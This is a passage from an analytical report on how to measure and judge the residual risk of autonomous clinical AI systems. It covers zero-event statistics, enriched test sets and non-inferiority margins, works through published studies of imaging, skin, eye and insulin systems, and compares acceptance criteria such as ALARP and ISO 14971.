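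Measuring serious harm directly takes far more cases. To show that the risk is no higher than 3 per 100,000 requests, the clinic would need about 100,000 requests without a serious injury, which would take five years. It would also have to separate injuries that the system caused from those that would have happened anyway. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* addressed this problem for a painkiller. If none of 1,250 patients had a liver event, that would have shown the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000, but the researchers expected about 16 such events in this population, so they added a control group. The clinic would need a control group too, because people with high blood pressure have strokes and heart attacks under any form of care.

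A study can also count zero harms because it didn't look hard enough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study searched for harm and how long it followed the patients. High potassium often causes no symptoms, so a clinic that waits for complaints will miss most cases. In the Kenyan study, 67 potentially harmful AI recommendations made it into the clinicians' final notes, and follow-up found no injuries. By the exact formula, up to 4.4% of such cases could still lead to injury. The same result for lisinopril would not rule out the 4% that the example assumes for P2.

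Repeated cases from the same patient weaken the evidence further, because they are not independent. In Kwong and colleagues' final silent trial, the 75 blocked kidneys came from only 28 patients. A patient who renews lisinopril four times a year adds less information than four patients who each renew it once.

Some teams want a single best guess as well as an upper bound. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5n), which gives a miss rate of 1.6% after 25 unsafe requests with no misses. They are right that multiplying several upper bounds makes a chain of estimates too pessimistic. But their formula can make a change look like an improvement on very little evidence. In one of their examples, a hospital changes its sepsis care and then sees no preventable deaths in 50 patients, compared with 1 in 100 nationally. The formula gives 0.8%,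 which suggests that the hospital has become safer, but even at the national rate there is a 60% chance of seeing no deaths in 50 patients. Teams can use the best guess as the central estimate, but they should base any claim of safety on the upper bound.

### Test sets with extra unsafe cases

The lisinopril system makes mistakes, so a test that allows none would only confirm that it is imperfect. The team needs enough unsafe requests to measure the miss rate with some precision. Waiting for 500 would take 25,000 requests, or 15 months. The team can avoid this wait by building an enriched test set, deliberately collecting unsafe requests from old records and other clinics.

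If the system misses 25 of 500, its miss rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3.4% to 7.3%. The whole interval lies below the clinician's 8%.

The price is that the chosen cases may be easier or harder than real ones. In the example, fixed exclusions stop 300 of the 400 unsafe requests a year, because the record clearly shows the problem. The other 100 are harder, and the system misses 20 of them, or one in five. The measured miss rate depends on how many hard cases the team puts into its set:

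| Hard cases in a test set of 500 | Misses | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 2% |
| 125, the same share as in real requests | 25 | 5% |
| 250 | 50 | 10% |

A study is most likely to err by underestimating the risk. The quickest way to find unsafe requests is to search the records for high potassium or a heart failure code, but that search returns exactly the cases the exclusions already catch.

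The team can correct for this by measuring easy and hard cases separately and weighting each result by its share of real requests. The team has to estimate those shares from a random sample with a full reference check, such as a silent trial. If hard cases turned out to be 40% of real unsafe requests instead of 25%, the miss rate would be 8%, and the system's advantage over the clinician would disappear. The team also gets the 2% share of unsafe requests from the random sample, because it cannot estimate that share from an enriched set.

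### Comparing the system with clinicians

The clinician's 8% miss rate is an estimate too. Suppose clinicians decide another, similar set of 500 unsafe requests and miss 40. The system's miss rate is 3 percentage points lower, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.1 points lower to 0.1 points higher, so the team has not quite shown that the system is better. The interval would usually be narrower if the system and blinded clinicians decided the same 500 requests.

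If a team needs to show only that the system is not much worse, it can use a non-inferiority test. The team fixes the largest acceptable difference, called the margin, before it sees the results. The system passes if the whole interval lies within the margin. With a margin of 1 point, the result above passes.

The team should calculate how many injuries the margin would allow before agreeing to it. Each extra percentage point in the miss rate means 4 more missed requests a year, of which 3 reach patients and cause 0.12 serious injuries. A margin of 5 points would allow another 0.6 serious injuries a year, which would double the estimated harm from wrong renewals.

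The margin also has to apply to the right measure. Chanda and colleagues used a 1-point accuracy margin to test whether their system answered dermatology questions as well as the language models it was built on. That margin is reasonable for exam questions, but it would be dangerous for renewals. Only 2% of requests are unsafe, so a system could miss half of them and lose just 1 point of overall accuracy.

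### Small groups of patients

A study may include very few patients from some groups. The Kenyan study included only 14 patients aged 60 or over and found no harmful advice among them. Its results table gives the interval as 0% to 0%, but under the exact formula the rate could be as high as 19%. Kwong and colleagues reported that their model caught over 90% of blocked kidneys in every subgroup they assessed, and took this as support for its safety. It caught all the blocked kidneys in girls, but the test included only six, so the true miss rate could be as high as 39%.

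To show a miss rate below 5%, the study needs 59 unsafe requests without a miss from each group, as many as it would need for the whole population. In the example, patients whose care is spread over several hospitals account for one in ten unsafe requests. Finding 59 unsafe requests from these patients would take about 29,500 ordinary requests, so the team should add more of these patients to the enriched set.

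If a team calculates 95% bounds for ten independent groups, the chance that at least one true rate lies above its bound can reach 40%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that works for other confidence levels. Using 99.5% for each group keeps the overall chance of such an error at about 5%, but the team then needs 104 unsafe requests without a miss in each group instead of 59. Few clinics could collect that many for ten groups. The team should choose the groups in advance, based on the hazard log, and exclude patients from autonomous renewal if it cannot test their group.

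### Testing the escalation rule

A system can achieve a low miss rate by escalating nearly every request, so the team should always report the miss rate together with the share of safe requests that the system escalated. Both rates can also change on live data. Kwong and colleagues set their model's threshold to catch 90% of blocked kidneys. On the original test set, the model caught 92% and wrongly flagged 31% of unblocked kidneys. In the final silent trial, it caught 97% but wrongly flagged 46%. If the lisinopril system shifted in the same way, it would miss fewer unsafe requests but could send clinicians more requests than they can handle.

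Escalating renewals when the model's confidence is low may not catch the wrong ones, because even a well-calibrated model can assign the same confidence to wrong and correct renewals. If 20 of 14,000 renewals are wrong, 99.86% are right. A model that gave every renewal a confidence of 99.9% would be almost perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate the 20 wrong ones from the rest.

The test should also include cases that were rare in the model's training data, such as very old patients and records with missing results. LaRocco and colleagues warn that language models tend to be overconfident, and cite a review of four widely used medical models, none of which could abstain.

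Escalated cases must stay in the analysis. Chanda and colleagues compared their system with the underlying models only on the 2,207 of 4,855 questions for which it had found enough evidence. The comparison was fair because all of them answered the same questions, but it doesn't show how the system would do on the other 55%. In the lisinopril study, cases like these would go to clinicians. The team should have clinicians answer the escalated requests under normal working conditions, and count the clinicians' errors and the patients who run out of tablets while waiting.

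### What reporting guidelines ask for

Several guidelines list what a published study of medical AI should disclose:

- **STARD-AI** covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, present it as a minimum set of criteria. According to *AUDIT-AI*, 14 of its 40 items are new for AI.
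- **DECIDE-AI** covers small, early studies in live care, including safety and how people use the system.
- **SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI** cover the protocols and the reports of clinical trials. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* lists the version of the algorithm, the handling of input data, the interaction between humans and AI, and an analysis of errors among the details they require.

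Silent trials have no formal guideline yet. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that an international project, CANAIRI, is developing one.

These guidelines make a study easier to judge, but they don't set a sample size. A lisinopril study could report every item and still include only five unsafe requests. The team should also state how many unsafe requests it tested, how it found them and how many patients they came from.

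## What studies of autonomous systems in use have found

Most of the evidence on autonomous clinical actions concerns software that reads X-rays, mammograms, and photographs of the skin or retina. Automated insulin pumps have a longer record of autonomous use, and language models have almost none. In most of the imaging studies, clinicians still looked at the cases, because the law or the hospital required it or because the researchers needed a comparison. These studies are good evidence of what the software would have missed, but they provide little evidence of how patients fare when nobody checks its results.

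The most useful figure for judging residual risk is the share of cleared patients whom the software cleared wrongly, because only cleared patients go without a human check. The software refers the rest to a doctor. Published summaries often omit this figure, though calculating it usually takes a single division.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a silent trial at five National Health Service (NHS) hospital sites. Over 12 months, a commercial program classified 12,422 of 63,083 adult chest X-rays, about 20%, as normal. Roughly 750 of those results conflicted with the labels that language software had given the radiologists' reports. After 412 labelling errors were excluded, experts found 31 clinically important misses. Most of the missed findings were subtle or overlapped with other structures.

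In the study by Storey and colleagues, the program would have cleared 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays, and it missed a significant finding in 31 of those, or 1 in 400 (0.25%). Storey and colleagues give the rate as 0.05% because they divide by all 63,083 X-rays, including the 50,661 that radiologists would still have read. If the hospitals had relied on the program, about one patient every 12 days would have received a normal report despite having a significant finding. The 31 misses don't include findings that both the program and the radiologist overlooked.

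A much larger study in Moscow arrived at the same 0.05%. Three AI products sorted 575,549 chest examinations from routine health checks, as Vasilev, in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations*, describes. The products called 54.8% normal, so the significant misses amount to about 0.09% of the cleared examinations, roughly a third of the British rate. The counts that Vasilev and colleagues collected in their review allow the same calculation for older studies:

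| Place | People examined | Share that the software cleared | Cleared wrongly, per 10,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | People at health checks | 54.8% | 9 |
| United Arab Emirates | Visa applicants | 71.5% | 8 |
| India | General population | 99.8% | 10 |
| United Kingdom | Adults at five NHS hospital sites | 19.7% | 25 |
| Singapore | Patients of a general hospital | 28.6% | 499 |
| Denmark | Patients of four hospitals | 8.5% | 769 |

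The Moscow and UK rows include only clinically significant misses, whereas the others include any missed abnormality. This explains part of the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Most of the rest comes from differences in how common abnormalities were among the patients. In the Indian study, only 3 in 1,000 people had an abnormal X-ray, so the software could miss a third of the abnormal X-rays and still wrongly clear few people. A team should also report the miss rate, because a person with lung disease could still have a high chance of being missed.

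The Moscow result calls for some caution. According to the review's table, the software flagged 260,058 examinations without one false alarm, while every other study had some. The researchers counted old disease and age-related changes as "not normal", which would reduce false alarms, but a count of zero is still hard to believe. Several of the study's researchers also wrote the review, which rated the study's risk of bias as low.

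In Denmark in 2023, Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested a commercial tool on old chest X-rays from 1,529 patients (*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*). The tool cleared 130 patients, but three chest radiologists judged ten of these X-rays abnormal, one of them critically. By the same standard, the ordinary radiology reports recorded 93.5% of critical abnormalities, against 99.8% for the software, and 72.3% of all abnormalities, against 99.1%. The comparison for all abnormalities probably overstates the software's advantage, because a report can leave out an old scar that the doctor who ordered the X-ray already knows about. Such omissions are less likely to explain the gap in critical abnormalities. The Radiological Society of North America describes a later study of 1,961 patients by Plesner's group, and Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly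 reducing workloads* reports that the software often made fewer critical misses than the radiologists.

Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy's *Limitations of using artificial intelligence services to analyze chest x-ray imaging* examined abnormal scans that several AI services had passed as normal, and classed 22% of these misses as clinically significant. Nearly half of the significant misses, or about one in ten of all misses, were lung nodules, some of which turn out to be early cancers. If no radiologist checked the scan, a missed nodule would keep growing until symptoms or another scan revealed it.

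Hospitals that want to use such software usually defend the remaining risk by clearing only X-rays for which the software's confidence is very high. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands tested ChestLink on about 20,000 X-rays. Oxipit, which makes ChestLink, reports that the software cleared 15% to 20% of them with a sensitivity of 99.9%. The hospital takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year and spends three to four minutes reading each, so clearing that share would save roughly 170 to 310 hours a year. Physicians there still validate the results, because Dutch law requires it. The hospital is modelling a setting with slightly lower sensitivity, at which the software would clear many more X-rays. That change would need new evidence, since the 99.9% figure applies only to the present setting.

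A second safeguard is the sample audit. *Clinician in the AI Loop*, by Hardian Health, a consultancy whose clients include Oxipit, describes a human who regularly checks some of ChestLink's reports. At the British rate of 1 significant miss in 400, an auditor who checked 100 cleared X-rays a month would expect to find one miss every four months, so a modest rise in the rate could go unnoticed for a year or more.

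There is also no settled definition of the "normal" X-rays that the software reports. Nash and colleagues point out that what is normal for a healthy young person may differ from what is normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease, and that studies use different definitions. A hospital therefore can't apply a published miss rate until it knows which findings the researchers disregarded when they classed X-rays as normal.

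### Breast screening

The Spanish AITIC trial is the strongest prospective evidence so far for leaving some mammograms to software alone. Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran it in Córdoba's screening programme between 2022 and 2024, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarises the results. The software scored 31,301 women's examinations from 1 to 10 and labelled those scoring 1 to 7 normal. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. Two other radiologists read every examination without AI, so each woman served as her own comparison and none depended on the software's classification.

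| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The software alone labelled 19,917 examinations normal. Eleven of those examinations, about 1 in 1,800, were of women with a cancer that the standard readers found. The AI strategy missed 24 of the cancers that the standard readers found, so the other 13 were in examinations that radiologists had read with the software's help. The strategy also found 54 cancers that the standard readers missed.

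These totals favour the AI strategy, but they combine the effects of two changes. Radiologists read the high-scoring examinations with AI support, which accounts for the extra cancers detected, and nobody read the low-scoring ones, which accounts for the 11 losses. A programme could adopt the support and keep a human reader for everyone, but the trial didn't compare the AI strategy with that option. The main argument for the autonomous step is that it saves 63.6% of all readings.

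Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin layers. The software's rate of wrong clearances was about 10 per 10,000 with tomosynthesis and 2 per 10,000 with ordinary mammograms, though both rates are based on few cases. Tomosynthesis may also have let the standard readers find cancers that nobody would have seen on an ordinary mammogram, in which case the rate for ordinary mammograms leaves out some missed cancers. Either way, a programme that uses tomosynthesis should not rely on the average rate across both types of mammogram.

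The AI strategy also recalled about 220 more women, a relative increase of 14.8%. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 5%, so this part of the trial failed. Allegretto writes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate achieved non-inferiority, which doesn't fit that margin.

The trial could not count interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a test of Google's software on 115,973 NHS mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. Of all the cancers found by then, the first human reader caught 43.7% and the software 54.1%. Both humans and software look far better in studies that count only the cancers found on the day of screening. When the researchers then ran the software at 12 sites without letting it affect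 care, its scores had shifted and they had to reset the threshold. In a programme that clears women on the score alone, such a shift would, before anyone noticed it, change how many women with cancer are cleared without a human reading their mammograms.

Better outcome data exist for a different action, in which AI decides whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial of this approach randomised 105,915 women and found that the rate of interval cancers was no worse with AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial supports using AI to reduce the number of readings but not to eliminate them.

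### Skin lesions

In England, a family doctor who suspects skin cancer can refer the patient to an urgent pathway, where DERM, an AI system made by Skin Analytics, examines magnified photographs of the lesion. DERM has European approval as a Class III device, the highest risk class, which allows it to discharge a patient whose lesion it classifies as benign without a dermatologist seeing the photographs. Skin Analytics reports in *DERM makes medical history* that the system is 99.8% accurate in ruling out cancer.

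*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital trust in Greater Manchester, where a dermatologist still checked DERM's proposed discharges. DERM referred 711 lesions straight to a dermatologist's clinic, and the pictures of another 208 were unsuitable. It proposed discharge for the remaining 311, and the reviewing dermatologist overruled it on 80. Biopsies found cancer in four of those patients, one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas.

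Four cancers in 311 patients is 1.3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 3.3%. At the company's figure of 99.8%, fewer than one would be expected. The two figures may not count the same cancers, and basal cell carcinoma rarely spreads. But the true number in Manchester could be higher than four, because the reviewer discharged the other 231 patients without a biopsy and the study doesn't include any cancers found in them later. The check required only 20 clinic visits for each cancer it found.

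DERM's headline sensitivity in the same study was 95.3%, compared with 88.5% for the dermatologists. The comparison is misleading because it covers only biopsied lesions and counts a dermatologist as wrong if cancer was not the first diagnosis on the form, even though the dermatologist was worried enough to order the biopsy. DERM labelled three further cancers, including an invasive melanoma, as actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch. Those patients still went to the clinic, but a hospital that gives such patches low priority might have left them waiting.

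The company's own evidence is much larger and more favourable. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, an evaluation at two NHS trusts, reported 1,150 confirmed cancers and no discharged patients who later returned with cancer in the same lesion. TheSECOND result depends on patients returning and on someone linking the two visits. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) noted in a commentary that the company had changed the algorithm while still collecting data. In its reply, *Response*, the company accepted that the commentary was partly right about attrition bias, which arises when patients with missing outcomes differ from the rest. It argued that the volume of data outweighed this bias, but a larger sample doesn't correct it.

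Skin Analytics set targets for DERM in advance. Sensitivity had to be at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and at least 90% for basal cell carcinoma and precancerous lesions. The company uses these targets to justify the residual risk, which makes its argument easy to test. DERM could miss 12 of the 249 melanomas in the evaluation and still meet the melanoma target. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a conference poster whose authors all work for the company, reports sensitivities between 94.6% and 98.1% for different types of lesion.

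The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use, found this good enough for a trial period but not for permanent approval. Hospitals may use DERM for three years while they gather specified evidence, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. They must monitor its performance regularly, and a health professional must review the cases of people with black or brown skin. NICE reviewed its guidance in March 2026 and left these recommendations unchanged.

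Skin Analytics maintains that its approval covers autonomous discharge for every skin type and offers the extra review because NICE asks for it. The Manchester data can't settle the disagreement because only 16 of the 1,230 records listed the patient as Asian and four as African. Even if DERM had made no errors in those 20 cases, its true error rate for these patients could have been as high as 14%.

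Skin Analytics (2026) reported a total of 24 NHS hospitals and more than 230,000 patients by June 2026, and announced the launch of DERM Zero, a version that works from an ordinary smartphone. The hospital studies used high-resolution pictures and a dermoscope, a lens that shows structures beneath the skin's surface. Phone pictures taken at home are a different input, so DERM Zero's miss rate needs to be measured separately.

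### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina without affecting sight at first, so patients need regular eye examinations. IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, grades photographs of the retina to determine whether a primary care clinic should refer the patient to an eye specialist. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised.

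The latest independent test shows that the software's usefulness depends heavily on obtaining suitable photographs. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) examined 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital without widening their pupils. Staff could not obtain a full set of images for 92 patients, and the software rejected the images of another 228, so only 63.4% received a grade. Compared with a specialist's examination through widened pupils, the grade was too high in 41.0% of patients and too low in 4.8%. The software performed best on severe disease, recognising 94.4% of cases.

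Hunfeld and colleagues consider overestimates safe because they lead to a referral, which holds as long as specialists can handle the referrals. The patients without a grade are the greater concern, because they were not a random group. Their average age was over 60, against 46 for those whom the software graded. Among the 63 patients with severe disease in the left eye, staff failed to get images in 37%, against 10.5% overall, so poor images are most common in the patients who most need a diagnosis. The system is cautious if the clinic refers everyone without a grade, but the 94.4% is a poor measure of how well it serves the clinic's patients if those without a grade are told to come back another time.

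Some of the failures came from inexperience in taking the photographs. A medical student who took some of them had 46.9% rejected on the first day and none by the fourth. After a break of more than six months, 18.8% were rejected. The study also didn't allow eye drops or a second attempt after the software rejected an image, so a clinic that allows both should have fewer failures.

The original trial had gone far more smoothly. Abramoff led it in primary care clinics, with 900 participants and operators who followed a standard training course. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports the results against thresholds that the researchers had fixed beforehand:

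| Measure | Threshold | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for more than mild disease | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Patients with usable images | none stated | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% |

The estimated sensitivity was above the required 85%, but its confidence interval extends below that. The software missed about 25 of the 198 trial participants with more than mild disease, so roughly one in eight of them would have gone home without a referral.

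Regulators accepted this partly because of what the test was compared with. Many people with diabetes never get the examination, because specialists are scarce or nobody refers them, as *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes. A test that finds seven cases in eight is a large gain over no examination, though it may be worse than a specialist. The disease also usually progresses slowly, so the next routine screening can catch some of the missed cases if the patient returns. The company further strengthened its case by registering the trial in advance and accepting liability for the software's errors, as Abramoff and colleagues describe.

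Even with a good reference standard, measured accuracy can depend on the grading criteria. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that in a Dutch validation, the software's sensitivity was 91% under one set of criteria and 68% under another, with the same patients and photographs. Nearly all of this evidence concerns accuracy. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) notes that few studies have measured whether patients do better, which here would mean how many kept their sight.

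### Insulin

Automated insulin delivery is the exception in this field because the software itself treats the patient, and has done so for about ten years. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program predicts future levels, and a pump adjusts the dose. In most systems the user still announces meals, but nobody approves the adjustments in between.

Tandem's Control-IQ system is a well-studied example. In a six-month randomised trial (Brown et al., 2019), 168 people with type 1 diabetes used either Control-IQ or a pump that they adjusted themselves with the help of a sensor. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the other group. Nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but one person on Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. The absence of severe episodes among the 112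 people on Control-IQ is compatible with a true six-month rate of up to 2.6%.

Much of Control-IQ's safety comes from fixed limits. It gives an automatic correction dose at most once an hour, and only 60% of the dose it calculates. It stops insulin when it predicts that glucose will fall too low. A wrong prediction therefore leads to a small error, which the system can correct using new sensor readings before the next dose.

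The limits don't help when the pump itself stops. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its phone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery. The FDA counted 224 injuries. The dosing algorithm had worked as designed, so a team that analysed only the algorithm would have missed the hazard.

Medical Economics reports a 2023 randomised trial of a voice assistant that told patients with type 2 diabetes how to adjust their insulin. Patients using it reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those under a physician's usual care. A safety case would also need the number of low-glucose episodes while doses were being adjusted.

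### Language models that diagnose or treat

There is little evidence on language models acting alone, although some have done well in tests. In April 2026, researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center published a test of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on real emergency cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model often outperformed the doctors. According to R&D World, with only the information available at check-in, it named the right diagnosis or a close one 67% of the time, over ten percentage points more than two physicians. However, other doctors had already treated these patients, so the model worked from the staff's notes and its answers did not affect anyone's care.

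Some comparisons also put physicians at a disadvantage. In a test on 56 difficult cases, Microsoft's diagnostic system solved about four times as many as physicians did, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, according to Medical Economics.

Most trials with real patients have tested AI systems that advise clinicians. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a 2026 randomised trial with more than 9,600 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. The model suggested diagnoses and treatments, and clinicians decided what to do with them. The trial supports using the model this way, but it can't show what would have happened to patients if the suggestions had taken effect without a clinician's decision.

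An autonomous system would also have to get its information from patients, which may be its weakest point. Researchers led by the Oxford Internet Institute gave members of the public ten medical scenarios, from a cold to bleeding on the brain, and randomly assigned them to use a chatbot or another method, such as an internet search. Reuters (2026) reports that the chatbot users made no better decisions than the others. A model that does well on a doctor's notes can still fail when a patient leaves out the decisive symptom.

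Emanuel and colleagues, writing in JAMA in August 2026, think AI alone will probably soon outperform both physicians and physicians who use AI at five basic cognitive tasks, according to epocrates. They may be right about ability, given how quickly the models are improving. But residual risk has to be measured for a particular system acting on particular patients, and hardly anyone has published such a measurement for a language model.

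### Why some of these actions are easier to defend

The imaging systems and the insulin pumps each make one kind of decision, and researchers can check whether each decision was right. The systems differ more in how much they leave to humans and how soon errors become apparent.

| Action and study | Share that would still go to a human | Evidence of the truth | When an error is likely to surface |
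|---|---|---|---|
| Report a chest X-ray as normal, NHS trial | 80% | Radiologist's report and expert review | When symptoms bring the patient back |
| Label a mammogram normal, Córdoba | 36% | Two independent readers, then a biopsy | At the next screening after two years, or when a lump appears |
| Discharge a skin lesion, Manchester | 75% | Biopsy, but only of suspicious lesions | When the patient notices a change |
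| Decide against an eye referral, Germany | 54%, if the clinic refers everyone without a grade | Specialist's examination | At the next eye screening |
| Adjust insulin, Control-IQ | None, dose by dose | The glucose sensor | Within minutes or hours |

Escalation was common in the imaging studies. Humans would still have handled four in five of the British chest X-rays and three in four of the Manchester skin lesions. The low error rates depend on that, so they don't support a supplier's promise of the same safety with half the escalations.

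Patients can rely on a later check to catch what an AI system missed only if someone has arranged that check. Breast and eye screening bring patients back on a schedule, but a smoker with a normal chest X-ray has no next appointment, and a patient who hears that a mole is harmless has less reason to watch it. Wrong clearances of chest X-rays and skin lesions are therefore more dangerous than the percentages suggest. A simple safeguard is to tell cleared patients which changes should bring them back and to make returning easy.

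The hypothetical lisinopril system has a narrow task and can escalate when in doubt, but its errors are discovered late. It also relies on clinic records, which may be out of date, whereas an imaging system works from a picture of what it is assessing, such as a mole. Low error rates in imaging are therefore weak evidence that a system that depends on records will make few errors, and its team would have to measure its error rate directly.

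## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The hypothetical lisinopril system causes an estimated 0.6 serious injuries a year through wrong renewals, or 3 per 100,000 requests. The clinic cannot decide whether to switch the system on from that estimate alone. ISO leaves it to the manufacturer to set the acceptable level of risk, so the team needs an acceptance criterion, a rule for judging the residual risk. Two reasonable criteria can lead to opposite decisions about the same system.

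### Five acceptance criteria

The simplest criterion is a fixed numerical limit, for example at most 5 serious injuries per 100,000 requests. Makers of imaging software often use such targets, like the 95% sensitivity for melanoma that Skin Analytics set for DERM. Testing a system against a limit is easy, but someone has to justify the number. One Danish radiology department asked its staff, including secretaries, what error rates they would accept from humans and from AI in assessing knee arthritis. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports average answers of 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI. The 44 answers varied widely, and the poll did not distinguish harmless errors from harmful ones.

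A limit per request also does not account for volume. If the clinic triples its requests to 60,000 a year, the risk stays at 3 per 100,000, but injuries rise from 0.6 to 1.8 a year. Like a miss rate, a limit means little without the share of cases that the system handles itself, and *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) recommends pairing the two.

A risk limit gives a system's makers no reason to improve it once it is under the limit. British workplace law avoids this by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces that law, uses a definition from a 1949 court judgment. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Employers must therefore adopt even a measure whose burden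 slightly outweighs its benefit. For major hazards such as chemical plants, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* defines gross disproportion as a cost-to-benefit ratio of at least 1 or 2 for small risks, and at least 10 for risks that are barely tolerable.

ALARP requires putting a price on each injury, and the result can change if any of the estimates used changes. The term is also ambiguous. Van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* explains "reasonably practicable" as technically feasible in practice and does not mention cost. A team that writes "ALARP" in its plan should say which meaning it intends.

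The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires manufacturers of medical devices to reduce risks "as far as possible", which it defines as the furthest they can go without harming the ratio of benefit to risk. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019) explains that manufacturers should keep adding controls until the next one would achieve nothing or would worsen that ratio, and that economic practicability does not justify unnecessary risk. ISO 14971 allows a policy of reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), as a contributor to the professional forum thread *14971 and afap* points out. In Europe, however, the manufacturer's criteria must also comply with the regulation, according to BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended*. It is hard to know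 when to stop adding controls under this criterion, because someone can nearly always think of another check. The wording may change, as the European Commission proposed amendments to the regulation in December 2025. They were still under discussion in June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026).

Non-inferiority trials test whether a system is worse than current care by more than a set margin. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, wants prospective studies in which AI prescribing matches or beats established practice. A system can meet this criterion with the same faults as current care, and small losses can add up from one system to the next. Suppose that clinicians miss 8% of unsafe requests and the margin is 1 percentage point. A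 system that misses 9% passes. If the clinic then compares each new system with the last one, the fifth could miss 13% even though every system passed its test.

The last criterion is that the benefits outweigh the risk. ISO 14971 uses it for the overall residual risk, and the European regulation applies it together with a requirement to reduce risk as far as possible. The criterion fails when the team measures the harms but only asserts the benefits, or when one group of patients receives the benefits and another suffers the harms.

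A team should probably combine these criteria. HSE does so by treating some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefit, requiring those below that level to be reduced as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and treating the smallest as broadly acceptable.

### Why the criterion comes before the results

Suppose the lisinopril team tests its system before choosing a criterion. The estimate of 3 per 100,000 is below a limit of 5 and below the 4.8 for a clinician working alone, but above the 1.5 for the AI system with an approving clinician. A team that has spent two years on the software will find good reasons to prefer the first two criteria, even if everyone is honest. Van Vroonhoven gives objectivity as the reason for putting the criteria in the risk management plan.

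Besides the limit, the plan has to state whether the central estimate or the upper bound must meet it. The 95% range for the system's harm is about 0.2 to 2 injuries a year, and 2 a year is 10 per 100,000. With a limit of 5 per 100,000, the system passes on the central estimate but fails on the upper bound. The plan should also name the denominator, the comparator, any margin, and the patient groups whose results must pass separately. In the Córdoba breast screening trial, a rise in recalls from 4.8% to 5.5% might have looked tolerable if the researchers had not set a margin beforehand.

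BSI notes that manufacturers must update their criteria for acceptable risk when the state of the art (what is currently accepted as good practice in medicine and technology) changes. The team should record the date and reason for each update and apply the new criterion to the next evaluation.

A criterion for acceptable risk works only if the action is defined. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) imagines a language model meant to detect lung cancer in X-rays. A doctor asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and the model answers, although its makers had assessed the risk for a different use. The supplier's settings can also contain a hidden judgement about acceptable risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) warns that an AI agent developed elsewhere may have a very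 different tolerance for risk from its user's. In the lisinopril system, the escalation threshold sets that tolerance, so the clinic should approve the threshold.

### Choosing the comparator

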